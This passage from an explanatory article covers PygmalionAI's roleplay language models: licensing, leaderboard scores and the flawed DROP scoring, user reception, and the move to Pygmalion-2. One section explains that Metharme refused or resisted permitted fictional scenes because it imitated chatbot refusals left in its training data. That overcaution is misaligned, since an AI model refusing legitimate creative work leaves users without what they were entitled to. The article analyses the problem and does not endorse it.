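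No court appears to have decided whether XOR files are derivative works, and Meta does not appear to have said whether it accepted them. Its March takedown notice concerned copies of LLaMA and did not mention XOR files or deltas. Meta has since objected to complete derivatives in at least one case, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, which describes a software project removing its Llama-based models after a legal notice.

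The best-known court rulings on LLaMA concern the books used to train it, not Meta's rights over models that other people made from it. Sookman (2025) describes a June 2025 decision that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train its models was fair use. In an earlier ruling, which Willison quoted in November 2023, the court called it "nonsensical" to treat the LLaMA models as adaptations of the plaintiffs' books.

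It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. The licence defines the software as programs, algorithms, source code and object code, and does not mention weights. If copyright does not cover them, Meta might still be able to enforce the licence as a contract against people who accepted it, but would have a harder time against someone who only downloaded a leaked or merged copy.

### Llama 2's new terms

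Meta removed the need for the XOR workaround when it launched Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, modify and distribute the model and its derivatives for more than research. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the agreement and a notice. Fortune (2023) pointed out that companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed a separate licence from Meta, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other large language models. Neither restriction prevented a volunteer group from publishing a fine-tune of Llama 2.

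PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-2-7b* contains ordinary weights under the Llama 2 licence, ready to download and run. That licence covers only Llama 2 and its documentation, so Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B, which were built on the original LLaMA, remained under the research licence of February 2023.

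## How good were they, and how were they received?

Several groups had already turned LLaMA into a chatbot by the time PygmalionAI released its models, but they were mostly trying to make assistants. Stanford trained Alpaca to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Stanford Alpaca*. Vicuna's developers wanted an open equivalent of ChatGPT and trained their model on conversations users shared, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) notes. A Berkeley group trained Koala, another general chatbot, on dialogue from the web. The European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* quotes the group as focusing on conversations with models such as ChatGPT. OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write conversations for its assistant.

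None of these projects was designed to play fictional characters, so they are imperfect comparisons for Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B, but they show what others achieved with the same family of base models.

### Benchmark scores

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used seven tests for a time. Pygmalion-7B averaged 40.29 on them and Metharme-7B averaged 41.50, according to the results attached to copies of PygmalionAI's documentation for the two models.

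Five of the tests are multiple choice. HellaSwag tests plausible continuations and WinoGrande tests ambiguous sentences, and LLaMA beat GPT-J on both. ARC consists of school science questions, MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses a true answer over a popular misconception. In the other two tests, the model must write its answer. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and DROP consists of questions that require counting or sorting information from a paragraph.

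The LLaMA-7B scores come from *Adding Evaluation Results*, a note by leaderboard-pr-bot, an automated account that copied leaderboard results into models' documentation. It posted similar notes for Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Pygmalion-6B. The Alpaca model here is another user's re-creation of Stanford's, and the Vicuna model is version 1.1.

| | LLaMA-7B | Pygmalion-7B | Metharme-7B | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | Koala-7B | Pygmalion-6B |
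|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 77.8 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 45.6 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 37.6 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 32.5 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K | 8.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| DROP | not given | 5.8 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 21.9 | 23.8 |
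| Average of all seven | – | 40.3 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 36.4 |
| Average without DROP | 46.4 | 46.0 | 47.5 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 38.5 |

The last row is the better guide because LLaMA-7B has no DROP score and the other models' DROP scores are unreliable. Pygmalion-6B is the weakest model in the table by a wide margin, yet it has the highest score on DROP. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* explains why results like this appeared. When a model correctly answered "10", then started a new line and made up another question, the scoring program didn't recognise the 10 as a number because of the line break, and it counted the extra words against the model. It also cut every answer off at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12. Better models often lost the most because they copied the layout of the solved examples more faithfully. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more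 than half of the examples to get correct results, and removed DROP from the leaderboard.

One user's variant of Pygmalion-6B matched the original to two decimal places on four of the seven tests, but Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Evaluation Results* gives it 5.56 on DROP, where the original got 23.75. That difference alone lowers its seven-test average by 2.6 points. Among the LLaMA models, Koala beats Pygmalion-7B and Alpaca beats Metharme-7B when DROP is included in the average, but both results are reversed without it.

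Pygmalion-7B scored almost exactly the same as LLaMA-7B. Their HellaSwag scores are identical to two decimal places, and their MMLU scores differ by a hundredth of a point. Pygmalion-7B did clearly worse only on GSM8K, and without that test its average would be slightly higher than LLaMA-7B's. PygmalionAI's training taught the model a way of talking without damaging much else except its arithmetic, which was already poor.

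The improvement over Pygmalion-6B was much larger. Pygmalion-7B scored about 10 points higher on HellaSwag, which matches the gap between the two base models, GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, in their developers' own figures. The gain seems to have come from Meta's base model rather than from PygmalionAI's fine-tuning.

Metharme-7B was meant to test whether instruction data made a roleplay model smarter. It beat Pygmalion-7B by only 1.4 points on the six-test average, and more than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA. All three assistants in the table also beat LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, so the instruction data is a likely cause. On MMLU's exam questions, Metharme-7B gained almost nothing, while Alpaca gained about 6 points over LLaMA-7B and Vicuna about 10.

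Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. For a later model, PygmalionAI reported standard errors of about 1.5 points on ARC and 1.4 on TruthfulQA. Metharme-7B's 2.3-point lead over Pygmalion-7B on ARC may therefore be chance, but its 4.6-point lead on TruthfulQA probably isn't.

### What the tests miss

Pygmalion-7B and LLaMA-7B were nearly equal on five of the six leaderboard scores, even though PygmalionAI had trained Pygmalion-7B on character dialogue and LLaMA-7B would only continue text. This is also a reason to distrust the leaderboard as a measure of roleplay.

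The tests could hardly have detected the difference, because each question stands alone, with no persona and no earlier conversation. A model could do well on all of them and still forget its character's name, speak for the user or give nearly the same reply every time.

PygmalionAI's developers eventually reached a similar conclusion. After using human testers to compare versions of their next models, they wrote that evaluation results "do not correlate with final model quality", and that versions with better benchmark results were sometimes worse. They blamed tests not designed for roleplay and the specific prompt formats their models needed. They did not publish the testers' ratings, so it is hard to know how strong the pattern was.

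Researchers soon built tests specifically for playing characters. One of them, the 2023 benchmark RoleLLM, included Alpaca and Vicuna among its baselines but not Pygmalion.

### The detective at the door

Runpod published the most detailed comparison of the new models' writing the month after their release. In it, Brendan McKeag set up a scene in which a detective named Morgan arrives at the user's door. He kept the opening vague and left the model to drive the story, then printed three replies each from Pygmalion-6B, Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B.

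McKeag said that both new models "clearly wipe the floor with 6b", which he thought cautious and uncreative. He found Metharme more evocative and Pygmalion-7B more factual. When Pygmalion-6B plays a detective, he says that he is investigating a murder, or just that they need to talk. In one of Pygmalion-7B's replies, the detective names the victim as Diana Vickers, a 21-year-old who lived alone. In one of Metharme-7B's, he is looking for Samantha Baker, a nurse who never came home from work.

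The replies he printed support what he says about their length and detail. But only three of the six replies from the 7B models describe a particular victim, and Metharme's have faults that he doesn't mention. In one, the model has the user invite the detective inside, a choice that belongs to the player. In another, the detective walks into the user's home and asks whether the user would like to sit down.

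In the samples, one reply from Pygmalion-6B and one from Pygmalion-7B begin with the same four sentences of narration. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, since the two models have different base models. The post does not explain the overlap. McKeag may have made a copying mistake or started one model from the other's text, or both models may have memorised the passage from shared training data.

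Even without this problem, three replies to one prompt are weak evidence. McKeag knew which model had written each reply, and he did not report the settings that control the replies' randomness and length. Runpod also had a commercial interest, since the post goes on to explain how to run the models on graphics cards that Runpod rents out. A better method was already in use by June 2023, when LMSYS was ranking general chatbots with 42,000 votes from people who compared replies without knowing which models had written them.

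### Users and "soul"

In a discussion on Lemmy, a network of online forums, rufus called Pygmalion-7B an "underwhelming successor" to Pygmalion-6B. This is one person's opinion, given without examples, and rufus wrote it after PygmalionAI had released Pygmalion-2, when there were better models to compare Pygmalion-7B with. The criticism was not simply nostalgia for Pygmalion-6B, because rufus also remembered adjusting character descriptions for days to get the older model to understand a role, and said it could barely follow narration.

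PygmalionAI's announcement of Pygmalion-2 provides broader, though second-hand, evidence that the upgrade disappointed some people. The developers wrote that the community considered Pygmalion-6B to have the most "soul", a word they never defined but used alongside creativity and expressiveness. They also said that people found many of Metharme's replies "soulless", and called this part of "one massive problem" with the 7B and 13B versions.

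That is hard to reconcile with Runpod's praise for Metharme's evocative writing. One possible explanation is that McKeag judged only opening replies. A description of a detective's confident stance and sharp gaze may seem vivid the first time but stale by the tenth, when every character is described the same way. The developers were also promoting a replacement, so they had a reason to dwell on the old model's faults. Still, their verdict deserves more weight than McKeag's, because they were criticising their own work and had heard from many more users than he had.

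### How a roleplay model learned to refuse

The other part of the problem was that Metharme tended to resist or refuse particular scenes, which PygmalionAI blamed on "improperly cleaned training data". The model's training explains this behavior, even though its developers warned that they had not tuned it to be safe.

Companies such as OpenAI train their chatbots to decline some requests, so a collection of thousands of sample answers from one of these chatbots will include some refusals. A developer who trains a new model on the collection without removing the refusals also trains it to imitate them. Training raises the probability of "I'm sorry, but I can't write that" just as it would for a line of dialogue.

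A small number of refusals can have a large effect if they are concentrated on one kind of request. In a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 examples, 500 refusals would make up only 1%. But if 1,000 of the examples ask for violent scenes, and 400 of the refusals are replies to those, then 40% of the violent requests are refused. A model trained on this data learns which replies tend to follow which prompts, so it will tend to refuse violent scenes far more often than 1% of the time.

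Once a model has begun a reply with "I'm sorry, but", it is also much more likely to finish the refusal than to answer in character. The refusal then stays in the conversation as an example of how the character talks.

The developers wrote, "If the data shows moral alignment, the model shows moral alignment." Developers can search their data for stock phrases such as "as an AI language model" and delete the examples that contain them. Stories in which the villain suddenly apologises and everyone learns a lesson are harder to catch because they contain no refusal, but a model trained on enough of them will write villains like that.

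PygmalionAI did not say which examples caused the refusals. Instruction data written by OpenAI's models is the most likely cause, because the team later removed some of it and the complaint concerned only the Metharme models. Metharme-7B also received ordinary instructions and roleplay requests in the same format, which probably made it easier for behavior to carry over from one to the other.

These accidental refusals were not a safety measure, and Pygmalion's own models had no known equivalent. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a study of language model services sold for malicious purposes, found that two of the services used the sibling model Pygmalion-13B.

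### Pygmalion-2

PygmalionAI tried to fix both problems by changing the data. For Pygmalion-2, which came out in 7B and 13B versions, the team removed all pure roleplay data written by OpenAI's models. Almost a quarter of the new dataset came from roleplay forums. The team also used stories, transcripts of people playing text adventures, and a few roleplay logs from Anthropic's Claude, which many users considered more expressive than OpenAI's models. It used only the Character.AI logs in its collection that people had submitted before Pygmalion-6B came out, partly to reuse the logs behind the model that users thought had the most soul.

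The developers still used some data from OpenAI's models. Their largest single source was OpenOrca, a collection of reasoning problems with machine-written answers, from which they took up to 400,000 answers by GPT-4. They called instruction data a "double-edged sword" that could greatly improve a model or make it soulless, but decided that OpenOrca's effect on performance justified using so much of it. They also included examples in which the model has to guess the instruction from the answer. The full dataset had 432 million tokens, about nine times as many as Pygmalion-6B's whole training run covered. This time they sent candidate versions to human testers and revised them in response.

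They kept Metharme's prompt format. Pygmalion-2 7B was called Metharme during development, and according to its documentation, the team decided "after much deliberation" that the format was superior to the classic Pygmalion one and easier to use. The format also let users switch the model between modes by changing the system text. PygmalionAI recommended starting that text with "Enter RP mode", followed by directions about staying in character and the kind of reply wanted.

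Not all users found it easier. In rufus's thread, ffhein could not get a popular chat program to add the required markers and typed prompts into its notepad instead. ffhein thought the 13B version was sometimes more eloquent than MythoMax, a popular blend of Llama 2 models, but tended to write novels instead of dialogue and to repeat a sentence in every turn. PygmalionAI's testers preferred a blend of Pygmalion-2 13B and MythoMax to MythoMax alone. *Mythalion 13B*, PygmalionAI's documentation for that blend, says the blend accepts both Alpaca's format and Pygmalion-2's. It is unclear how widely people still used the Metharme format in 2025 and 2026.

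Pygmalion-2 7B averaged 44.66 over the leaderboard's seven tests and 51.1 without DROP, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*. Its six-test average is 3.6 points above Metharme-7B's, but most of that gain comes from MMLU, where the score rose from 35.9 to 49.1. The ARC score rose by only 0.3 points, and the HellaSwag score did not improve.

PygmalionAI cannot take all the credit for the improvement, because it had also changed the base model. Epoch AI's *Llama 2-7B* lists the new base at 39% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 34% for LLaMA-7B, with little difference on HellaSwag. The new instruction data may have helped too, since Alpaca and Vicuna had both improved on LLaMA-7B's MMLU score without a better base. Separating the two effects would require training the original LLaMA on the new dataset or Llama 2 on the old one, and PygmalionAI published neither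 experiment.
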